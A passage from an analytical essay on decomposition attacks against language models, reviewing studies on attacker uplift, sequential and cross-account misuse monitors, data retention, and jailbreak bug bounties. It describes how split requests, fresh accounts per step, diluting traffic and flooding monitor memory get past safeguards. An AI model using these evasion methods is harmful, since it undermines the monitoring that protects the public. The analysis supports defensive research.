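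GPT-4o planned the steps and the agents carried them out, so the attacker needed little skill. A search engine could not replace the agents, because the tasks are actions inside a company's systems. A dishonest employee with the same access could do many of the steps by hand, and the experiment did not measure how much time or expertise the agents saved. To confirm that the tasks were hard, the researchers gave the whole versions to a small Llama model with its refusals removed, and it completed none. They did not test it on the split versions, so it is unclear how much of the success came from a strong agent and how much from dividing a hard task into easy ones.

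The result for GLM-5.3 is more informative about uplift because anyone can download this model. It completed at least as many split tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so on this benchmark, an attacker who already had GLM would have gained nothing from either, though GPT-5-mini or Haiku would have helped somewhat.

### Fraud with an innocent explanation

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AISI tested 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of company executives, and identity theft. They wrote sets of 12 questions covering a fraud from planning to expansion. One version of each set stated a criminal purpose, and the other asked for the same information but gave an innocent reason, such as research for a presentation.

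Both versions split the fraud into the same stages, so the comparison shows the effect of hiding the purpose rather than of splitting the task. Mai and colleagues describe it as evidence that decomposition works, but it is more relevant to the intent view. The comparison doesn't test an attacker who asks ordinary questions without giving a reason.

GPT-4.1 graded the replies from 1 to 6 on two scales, one for ready-to-use help and one for information. A refusal scored 1 on both. A 2 meant generic material on the first scale and the equivalent of a basic web search on the second. An innocent explanation raised the average score by 0.86 points for ready-to-use help and 1.20 for information. Overall, 88.5% of replies scored 2 or less on the first scale and 67.5% on the second.

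Those shares include the half of the tests where the user admitted to planning a crime, so they understate what a more careful criminal would get. But users did not get much help in the innocent version either. Claude Sonnet 4's average score for ready-to-use help was 2.03 in that version, up from 1.25, which is still about the level of generic material.

A small Llama model with its safeguards removed gave the most ready-to-use help, averaging 3.26 on the innocent version, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.45. A fraudster would have done better with this free model than with the guarded ones, so the guarded models probably provided little uplift. The comparison with a search engine is weaker, because it relies on experts' judgment of what people could find online. The questions also never changed in response to the replies, and the newest models were from 2025.

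### Training a model on harmless answers

An attacker can also use harmless answers without ever assembling them. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, collected a guarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions and trained an open model on them. They then tested the open model on eight tasks concerning chemical weapons and calculated how far the training had moved it toward a stronger model:

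share of the gap closed = (trained score − original score) ÷ (stronger model's score − original score)

Training Llama 3.3 70B on harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed 39% of the performance gap between Llama and a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training it on chemistry textbooks or its own answers closed little of the gap or made it worse. This difference is the best evidence in these experiments that a guarded model's harmless answers can contribute something that public material doesn't, although a person might learn more from a textbook than a model does.

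Harmless answers also helped more when the guarded model was newer, with those from Claude Opus 4 closing 71% of the same gap. Refusing harmful questions did reduce the help somewhat. In a separate comparison, answers to harmful questions closed 51% of the gap, compared with 34% for answers to harmless ones.

An AI judge produced these scores. It agreed with human experts on 88% of the pairs of replies they compared, but in a separate check it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers planted. Nobody tested whether the instructions would work, so the percentages measure the quality of the text, not how dangerous the instructions are.

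None of Claude's answers here would fail the output test. The first forbidden output comes from the open model, after the attacker has stopped using Claude.

### People with a search engine

Most attackers already have a search engine. In January 2025, a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues give this as an example of misuse spread over separate questions. It is a weak example of uplift, because an ordinary search would have answered the fireworks question.

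In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult questions relevant to biological weapons, and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use several language models with safeguards from 2025, while others had only the internet. The models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology test, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts using the internet.

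About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign that the safeguards had hindered them. They did not have to split their requests into harmless steps, so the study doesn't show how much splitting adds. It does show that models with safeguards can give novices much more help than a search engine does, often with no jailbreak. The models alone frequently outperformed the people using them, so most of the help probably came from the models. On one long task, however, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and people with models did no better than those without, so an attacker who already has the right source may gain much less.

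The quality of a model's replies alone doesn't show whether they help someone write a better attack plan. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with limited training wrote attack plans with either a model or a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had been used. The experts sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over the search engine for only one of four types of weapon, radiological.

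A plan still has to work in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that together resembled making a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use leading models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

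So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants with models did get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that they were about 1.4 times as likely as the others to succeed on a typical task, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62, so there may have been no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

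The models in this trial had no safety classifiers, so participants had little need to split their questions into harmless pieces. Someone limited to such pieces would probably have done no better than the participants did. The same may not be true of hacking, where an agent can carry out the steps itself.

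## Whether anyone can see the pattern across the steps

A decomposition attack is easier to call a safeguard failure if some safeguard could have caught it. The town could catch the three questions about the bids by keeping a list, for each account, of the bidders that still fit the answers so far, and refusing any question that could cut the list to one. It would answer the first two questions and refuse the third. But this works only if the town keeps records and the user asks everything from one account.

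Most harmful tasks have no such list, so a monitor has to judge from the text whether a series of requests is building toward harm. How well it can do this depends on how much text it is given.

| What the defender examines | Who holds the data | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | The developer, while the model is answering | Every other request |
| One conversation | The developer, and usually the deployer | The user's other conversations |
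| One account over weeks | The developer, if it keeps records | The user's other accounts |
| Linked accounts | The developer, if something connects them | Accounts that it fails to connect, and other companies' models |
| Several companies | Each company holds its own part | Models that people run privately |

The pattern is harder for the developer to see when a business deploys the model and sends all its customers' requests through one account, because the business may be the only one that knows which customer asked what.

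### Reading a conversation step by step

A sequential monitor is a second model that judges each new step together with the steps before it. Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested inexpensive ones in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, using a dataset that covers question answering, image generation and work by agents. The agent tasks include 582 harmful ones, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones for comparison. The split attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

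A small model with carefully written instructions stopped 93% of the attacks. It did better than o3-mini, a reasoning model, in the same role, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half. The small monitor's results held up even when the researchers made the attacks harder to recognize by mixing unrelated harmless requests in among the steps. The scoring was generous in one respect, because a flag counted at any point up to the step that put the harmful goal within reach. A monitor could therefore get credit for flagging the first message, before anything suspicious had happened.

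In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested timing more strictly. They turned the agent tasks into full transcripts, including the agent's actions, and marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the attack. The table gives results for one monitoring model, at settings that wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

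| What the monitor reads and rates | Attacks flagged at any point | First flag falls within the marked stretch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, rating only the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages picked out of the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The monitor that read the whole conversation caught many more attacks, but its first flag usually came too early. This is partly due to the scoring, since the monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent acted on it. But when the researchers looked at 21 of the early flags, many were for preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful had happened at all. A monitor that reacts to preparation will also stop honest people who are preparing something harmless.

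Monitors that rated the agent's actions also wrongly flagged transcripts in which the agent refused the harmful step as soon as it came up and no harm followed. With most of the models tested, they flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts. One model wrote all the transcripts and simulated the tools, so the exact rates may not carry over to real traffic.

False alarm rates also depend heavily on where researchers set the threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a tracker that adds up risk over a conversation. With the threshold set to catch 90% of attacks in the project's own benchmark, one version wrongly flagged 12% to 20% of about 1,000 ordinary conversations, and a simpler version flagged none. But with its threshold set on a different dataset, the simpler version flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in a sample.

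### One account over many sessions

A user who starts a new conversation for each step gets around all of these monitors. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) compared ways of delivering the same split tasks to nine models. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time when all the steps came in one message, 26% when they came one by one in a single conversation, and 37% when each had its own session. Refusals became rarer from the first method to the third. On two of the nine models, splitting gave the attacker no meaningful benefit.

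Their defense, also called Magnet, tracks what an account has obtained and ignores the reasons its user gives. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. A model then checks the replies from each session for these components and adds any it finds to a running record for the account. The system flags the account once it has collected a set share of the components on any one list.

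In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75% of the attacks, compared with 45% when the same model judged each session separately. Isak and Dressman don't state a false alarm rate, but if half of the scenarios were attacks, their other scores imply that Magnet wrongly flagged roughly 4% of the harmless ones. Experts have to write Magnet's lists in advance, so it misses any attack that nobody has listed. Once an item is ticked, an attacker can't hide it by adding harmless sessions, and repeating the same request adds nothing to the record.

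A simpler idea is to give a model the account's whole history and ask whether anything looks wrong. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, found that this worked poorly. The study used one set of attacks diluted with ordinary messages and another with wording softened so that the attack showed only across sessions. A judge model with the complete log detected about half as many attacks in the second set as in the first, and so did a judge that read one session at a time. The complete log fit easily into the model's memory, so the judge missed these attacks despite having all the evidence. A system that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments worked well on both sets. Each set had only 54 scenarios, and the models all came from one company, so the test is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

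Keeping only the most suspicious fragments creates a different weakness, because copies of one part of an attack can push out the other parts. Isak and Dressman tested this on a similar system that kept 20 messages. Adding 25 copies lowered the share of attacks it caught from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's detection rate stayed between 62% and 73%.

### Connecting different accounts

Developers sometimes connect separate sessions. Anthropic identified the 2025 espionage campaign this way, according to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. But such an investigation can take place after much of the damage is done. Brown and colleagues wanted to connect accounts while an attack was still under way.

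Researchers built an attack in which one model supervises a hacking task and gives narrow pieces of it to agents under different accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one agent's work at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks by agents. The supervising model solved none of the tasks by itself, but it solved 37% to 40% with the help of stronger agents that never received the whole task.

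The defense scores every request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Since this happens rarely, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly blocked |
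|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The improvement is modest, and both monitors did worse when there was more harmless traffic to search. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests, so some attackers counted as caught may still have finished. Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found ways to make related requests look unrelated, and the researchers changed how the monitor grouped requests in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to jailbreak a model tend to reuse the same wording across accounts.

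*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account information. It relies on a small model trained to recognize when different-looking requests serve the same harmful goal. The system compares each new request with all stored earlier ones, whoever sent them, and blocks it if the match is close enough. A second model detects near-copies of requests that TwinGate has already classified and repeats the earlier decision, which keeps popular harmless questions from being flagged.

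TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of attacks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A sequential monitor modeled on Yueh-Han and colleagues' design blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. That comparison is unfair to sequential monitors, which need requests grouped by conversation, because the test mixed everyone's requests together. TwinGate also can't recognize an attack from its first request. In one test, it first intervened at the third request on average, by which time the user asking about the bids would have narrowed the bidders to two.

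TwinGate's false alarm rate was much higher in a harder test. In their study of accounts that a developer can't link, Sun and colleagues ran TwinGate on a new set of programming tasks and on honest requests for the same pieces of code. Settings that let through nearly all of those honest requests blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary, unrelated traffic, and TwinGate could avoid this only by blocking almost nothing.

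### Why most flagged accounts would be innocent

Even a good monitor flags mostly innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor flags 90% of malicious accounts and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million accounts:

- 100 are malicious, and the monitor flags 90 of them
- 999,900 are honest, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them

So only about 1 flagged account in 110 is malicious. Catching every attacker would only raise this to 1 in 101. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more.

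| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Honest accounts flagged, out of a million | Malicious share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | Almost half |

The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, and the true share probably varies a lot by product and type of harm. But the assumed share is much lower than the share in most of the experiments. Magnet's test set was balanced between attacks and harmless histories, and even the hardest test of the account-linking monitor had one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones.

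TwinGate's 0.2% false-alarm rate is a share of requests, not accounts. If each harmless request has an independent 0.2% chance of a false alarm, someone who sends 100 of them has an 18% chance of setting off at least one. A developer that acted against an account after a single alarm would therefore affect far more than 0.2% of its honest users.

If a second reviewer examines the 10,089 flagged accounts, confirms 90% of the malicious ones and clears 99% of the honest ones, 81 malicious accounts and about 100 honest ones remain flagged, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. This is a good reason to have a monitor that uses little compute pass suspicious cases to a more careful one, as the account-linking system does. In practice the second check would help less, because whatever made an honest user look suspicious to the first monitor may also mislead the second.

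A developer can accept more false alarms if its response to each one is mild. Suspending 10,000 honest customers to stop 90 attackers would be hard to defend. Refusing each of those customers one answer would be much less drastic, and in the town's case one refusal is enough to keep the winner secret.

### Thirty days of stored data

A monitor can compare a request with earlier ones only if the developer has kept them. Many businesses had paid for "zero data retention", under which the developer does not store their prompts and replies. Anthropic ended that option for Fable 5 when it launched the model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so analyzing each exchange and then discarding it is not enough. It also mentions attackers who steal a customer's login.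 They would inherit an honest customer's record, and a change from that customer's normal behavior may be the only sign that something is wrong.

As of November 2026, the default rule covers every version of Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless it needs them for a safety investigation or is legally required to keep them. Automated systems check the stored data for harmful content. Users of the company's older models can keep their existing settings.

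A 30-day window covers a user who spreads a task over a few afternoons, but if someone takes several months, the records of the early steps could be deleted before the task is finished. A longer window would catch more but reduce everyone's privacy further. TwinGate describes the same conflict and reports that merging similar old requests left only a quarter as many records as requests, with little loss of accuracy. Merging saves storage and limits what a leak would expose, but the developer still has to process every request.

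The burdens fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. Banks, hospitals and law firms must keep their clients' information confidential, and The Stack reported that the rule put some business customers off. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also raised the concern that the government might see data stored for safety monitoring. Pramod and colleagues, who build monitors, acknowledge that a monitor is a form of surveillance and that false alarms are therefore an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

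Anthropic changed course within three months. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company was introducing new protections for businesses along with Fable 5.1. The system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of that data and send any warnings to the customer. The customer's own staff review them, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data or the warnings.

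OpenAI announced a system called Private Safety Processing in August. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the system monitors for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs.

Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank worried about a dishonest employee or a stolen password. It is less reassuring if the customer is the attacker, since the warnings go to the customer. Anthropic reduces that risk by limiting the system to eligible organizations, which are still subject to its usage policy and real-time classifiers. Anthropic doesn't explain whether its automated systems can compare data held by different customers, which they would have to do to detect a task divided among several customers.

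The new system was due to reach customers in stages from autumn 2026. Until it does, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. For those customers, Anthropic has for now given up the stored records it had described as necessary for detecting misuse across sessions.

### What companies tell each other

Even with perfect records, one company could not recognize a task that a user divides among several companies. But the Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports with officials before publishing them, and take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic is also drafting a severity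 scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would help companies describe jailbreaks in the same terms.

These arrangements deal with attacks that someone has already noticed. A warning about a new technique helps other companies look for it, but each still has to find it in its own records. If a user splits the three questions about the bids among three companies, the companies would have to compare ordinary requests before anyone had a reason to suspect them in order to catch the attack, and none of these arrangements does that.

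Sharing on that scale would also intrude on customers' privacy far more than 30-day retention. Customers who objected to one company storing their prompts would hardly accept several companies pooling them. The companies could share less, for example only the payment details or network addresses of suspended accounts. This would make it harder for a known attacker to start again at another company, but it wouldn't help them identify a new one.

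### Steps that nothing connects

Suppose the town receives the three questions from three new accounts. The questions may come from one losing bidder or from three strangers who will never share the answers with each other. The cases differ in who puts the answers together, but that happens outside the town's records. The records are identical in both cases, so even a better monitor could not use them to tell the cases apart.

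The town could still protect the secret by keeping one list of remaining bidders for the whole public. Once any two people had asked the first two questions, it would refuse to answer the third for anyone. A reporter who had asked nothing else would get no answer because of what strangers had asked.

Sun and colleagues measured this trade-off with 91 programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code. They gave one monitor an unfair advantage by telling it exactly which piece each request would supply. When the monitor kept a single record for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the honest requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no honest requests but also stopped no attacks, because the attackers used a new account for every step.

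The other monitors had to work from the text. Sun and colleagues allowed each to block at most 1% of the honest requests for the same code and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On the main test, the best monitor that stayed within both limits stopped about 2% of attacks. On unfamiliar kinds of task, at least 99% of attacks got through on the first attempt and all of them by the second. These limits are strict, but even with up to 10% of the honest requests blocked and thresholds tuned on the test itself, the best monitor let 60% of the attacks through.

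The tasks were artificial, and the researchers generated the honest requests to match the attacks piece by piece. If hardly any honest users ask for a piece in practice, a developer could block it without affecting many of them. But the result is strong evidence against the idea that a clever enough monitor would solve the problem by itself.

A developer can see more of the pattern by making accounts harder to replace. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between identities, payment, limits on the number of requests, and credentials that prove something about a user without revealing who they are. Isak and Dressman suggest tracking payment methods and devices instead of user names. Most of these measures also make it harder for honest people to use a model anonymously.

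This affects how fair it is to call the result a failure. If one account asks all three questions, the town had enough information to refuse the third, and its safeguards failed in a fairly ordinary sense. If three unconnected accounts ask them, the town could have protected the secret only by refusing people who had done nothing suspicious. The safeguards still didn't keep the secret, but it is much harder to say that the town should have noticed.

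Models that people run on their own computers leave no records with any company. An attacker who has one needs a guarded model only for the harder steps, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The guarded model provides uplift on those steps, so they are the ones its developer most needs to recognize. But as local models improve, attackers will need the guarded model for fewer steps, and a monitor that looks for a pattern across many requests may have only one or two to examine.

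## How responsibility divides among developers, deployers and attackers

Suppose a losing bidder uses the three permitted questions to find out that bidder 6 won, and then threatens bidder 6. The losing bidder is to blame for the threat, whether or not the questions count as a jailbreak. But the town, as the deployer, gave the model the result and decided which questions it could answer. The developer trained the model and runs it for many other customers, and probably doesn't know about the building contract.

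Under the output test, the developer is responsible for each reply. If no reply breaks the rules, the developer has done its job, and any fault lies in the rules. Under the intent test, the attacker bears most of the responsibility because they hid their reason for asking, though the developer should still look for signs of a harmful purpose. Under the result test, anyone who could have seen how the steps fit together or stopped the task shares responsibility.

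What each developer, deployer or attacker could have known and done is a better guide to their responsibility than whether the attack counts as a jailbreak.

### What each party knows and can do

| Party | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests and replies from its customers' accounts, for as long as it keeps them; techniques that researchers have reported | Train the model to refuse, run classifiers, verify users, link and suspend suspicious accounts, warn other companies |
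| Deployer | What its product is for, what it has told the model, and often which customer sent each request | Keep secrets out of the model, narrow what the model may answer, limit each customer's questions, report misuse to the developer |
| Attacker | The goal, every piece, and every other model or tool involved | Give up the task |
| Intended victim, and services such as e-mail providers | What arrives, such as a message or an attempted break-in | Filter messages, repair software, report the attack |

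Only the attacker knows the whole plan. That makes blame easy to assign, but it doesn't help anyone prevent the harm.

The town could have protected its secret without any monitoring, by withholding the result from the model until the announcement. The developer couldn't have done this, because it didn't know there was a secret. But if someone spreads a hacking campaign across several businesses' products, each business sees only its own customers, and the developer may be the only party with records from all the businesses.

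*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety problem. Traditional safety engineers work on "downstream" safety, which means assessing a system in the setting where people use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on large language models mostly concerns "upstream" safety, meaning dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model that explains how to make bombs.

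The bid leak is a downstream problem, since it exists only because of what the town told the model. A decomposition attack aimed at a weapon is harder to classify. The developer can foresee the harm without knowing anything about the product, but whether an ordinary chemistry question contributes to it depends on who is asking and what else they have asked. The developer therefore has the clearest reason to prevent the harm, but a deployer may have some of the information needed to do so.

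### "AI safety is not a model property"

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers can't prevent most misuse by changing the model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing e-mail might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing e-mail, its developer would have to stop it from writing e-mails at all.

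They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of what an attacker would ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to ensure it never helped one. For disinformation, they cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A propagandist could have a model summarize news stories accurately and add the misleading context separately, which is close to a decomposition attack.

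Narayanan and Kapoor separate such cases from jailbreaks, which they consider potentially fixable. Someone can get a model to write a persuasive e-mail without defeating its training. By this distinction, the three questions about the bids are not a jailbreak, and training the model to resist jailbreaks would not protect the secret.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. A developer can still refuse to generate any nude images, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefit often outweighs the drawbacks, whereas for refusing to write any e-mails it would not. So their argument allows developers to block ordinary requests, depending on how many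 honest users would lose something they need.

In the case of Fable 5, blocking security testers and some routine debugging along with real attacks probably kept dangerous help from some attackers, but it also hindered honest programmers, as would be expected from the essay's argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor think most defenses should be placed where attacks arrive. E-mail scanners and lists of malicious links work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They concede that such defenses can be a heavy burden on everyone else. For instance, people have to find new ways to judge whether a video is authentic, because any video might now be artificial. Developers profit from the beneficial uses of their models, so Narayanan and Kapoor hold that they have a moral responsibility to bear some of the burden of the harmful ones.

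Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or in the way a business deploys it. Cullen thinks that finding the best place takes skill and that blanket statements ruling one out are unhelpful. This is sensible but doesn't refute much, because Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defenses to be outside the model but don't call work on models useless.

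A better reply for people who want developers to guard against aggregate misuse is that the developer has more context than the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that finding misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can review an account with hundreds of requests instead of judging each one alone. The analyst may also have the finished attack as evidence of what the user intended. If so, the phishing example shows that a developer shouldn't rely on the model to recognize misuse, but the developer may still have a duty to look for it.

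This reply is weak when nothing connects the attacker's accounts. It also supports a duty to investigate and suspend accounts more than a duty to prevent attacks, because the model may have given all its answers before an analyst reads any of them.

Some of the essay's examples are dated. The essay claimed that information about creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard part was obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models gave novices an advantage over the internet, which suggests that such knowledge was harder to get online than the essay claimed, though Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial fits the essay better. An agent that writes an e-mail, builds the web page it links to and sends the e-mail also has far more context than a chatbot had in 2024, unless the attacker divides those jobs among several agents.

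### Which reports developers accept as jailbreaks

A company that invites outsiders to report jailbreaks has to decide which reports qualify. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a program for cyber jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a site where companies collect reports of security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as unusually open. Researchers don't have to sign a nondisclosure agreement, may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

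The biology programs restrict disclosure much more tightly. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may reveal that the program exists and that they take part, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI (2026) requires an NDA for its biology bounty. In July, it made the bounty a permanent private program and doubled the reward.

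Other bug bounty programs exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as hijacked agents, but left jailbreaks to its private programs. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its general bug bounty and asks people to report them by e-mail instead. Google's bounty for AI flaws also excludes them, SecurityWeek reported in October 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them too.

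| Program | Open to | Jailbreaks it accepts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone | Possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None |
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | Universal ones that get detailed answers to a set list of questions | Up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | Universal ones that defeat a set challenge | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success |
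| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Researchers who apply | None, apart from possible exceptions for direct paths to harm | For other flaws |
| Anthropic, general bug bounty | Security researchers | None | For other flaws |
| Google, AI bounty | Security researchers | None | For other flaws |

The companies' published descriptions of these programs don't mention decomposition attacks. It is hard to see how such an attack could win one of the biology bounties under their rules.

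OpenAI's bounty rules have become less favorable to attacks made of several prompts. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one jailbreak prompt that got answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several jailbreak prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that worked on all five of its questions, each time from a new chat and without triggering moderation. Someone who worked out all five answers from dozens of ordinary questions would have no such prompt to submit, and could receive at most one of the smaller awards that OpenAI gives at its discretion.

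Anthropic's biology bounty applies an output test, defining a universal jailbreak as a technique that "reliably elicits policy-violating responses" whatever the request. In the town's case, the three permitted answers would earn nothing, although together they reveal the winner. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in 2024 and has since more than doubled the maximum, but it still rewards the same kind of attack.

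One stated aim of the biology bounty is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring can detect attacks. Participants get a free version of the model that they may use only for authorized testing. The bounty is probably a poor test of monitoring for decomposition attacks, because the testers' requests are already separated from other traffic. The developer's main difficulty is finding a few related requests among millions from ordinary customers.

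The cyber program is the most likely to consider a decomposition attack, since its reports don't have to involve a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting, and its cyber classifiers don't cover fraud or scams unless malware or some other cyber element is involved. The program might consider a report from a researcher who used routine coding questions to assemble an attack tool, but a romance scam assembled the same way would be outside its scope.

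Parts of a decomposition attack might also qualify under other categories of OpenAI's public program. The program accepts reports of ways to evade account suspensions or manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide which accounts to trust, and an attacker who spreads a task over many accounts may need to do either. It also accepts reports of an agent performing a harmful action if the harm is plausible and material, and a series of harmless-looking jobs could lead to such an action. Outside these categories, OpenAI may reward a flaw that gives a direct path to harm, but only if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". No single repair of the model would be enough for the questions about the bids.

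Ordinary security programs already allow for small flaws that add up. Anthropic's general bug bounty asks for one vulnerability per report, unless the researcher has to chain several together to demonstrate their effect. The town's three answers also form a chain, but none of them is a flaw, so there is no vulnerability to report under the usual rules.

### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

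Google (2023) set out early criteria that distinguish jailbreaks from attacks on other people. A hidden prompt injection that changed a victim's account was in scope, while making a product generate forbidden content in one's own session was not. This distinction is reasonable for a security program, which exists to protect users from intruders, but it leaves out harm that a user does to someone else with the model's help.

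Google's 2023 criteria also included an early version of the result test. Google would not reward anyone for using an AI product to do something harmful that other tools already made possible, such as finding a vulnerability in open-source software. In 2026, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something very similar, and their finding led the US government to impose export controls. The finding would not have qualified for a reward under Google's criteria.

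When Google opened its separate AI bounty in 2025, it said a reward program was not the right format for content problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google asked researchers to use the reporting tools inside its products instead. The team behind Google's earlier program did plan grants for chosen researchers to study jailbreaks and other excluded problems, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

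Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give a reply a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or file a legal complaint about it. Neither option has a place to describe the attack method, and Google doesn't confirm that it received a thumbs-down. These tools work poorly for reporting ordinary jailbreaks and are useless for reporting a decomposition attack, because each reply is harmless on its own and the user has nothing to mark as unsafe.

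Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's explanation that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They are probably right about disguised requests. Google's explanation is more convincing for decomposition attacks, since a classifier trained on a few examples of the individual steps would learn to block ordinary questions. But even if a problem takes years to fix, a company should want to hear about it early.

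Bug bounty payouts suggest which flaws companies most want to find. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is more than three times its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology.

### The case for outside grading

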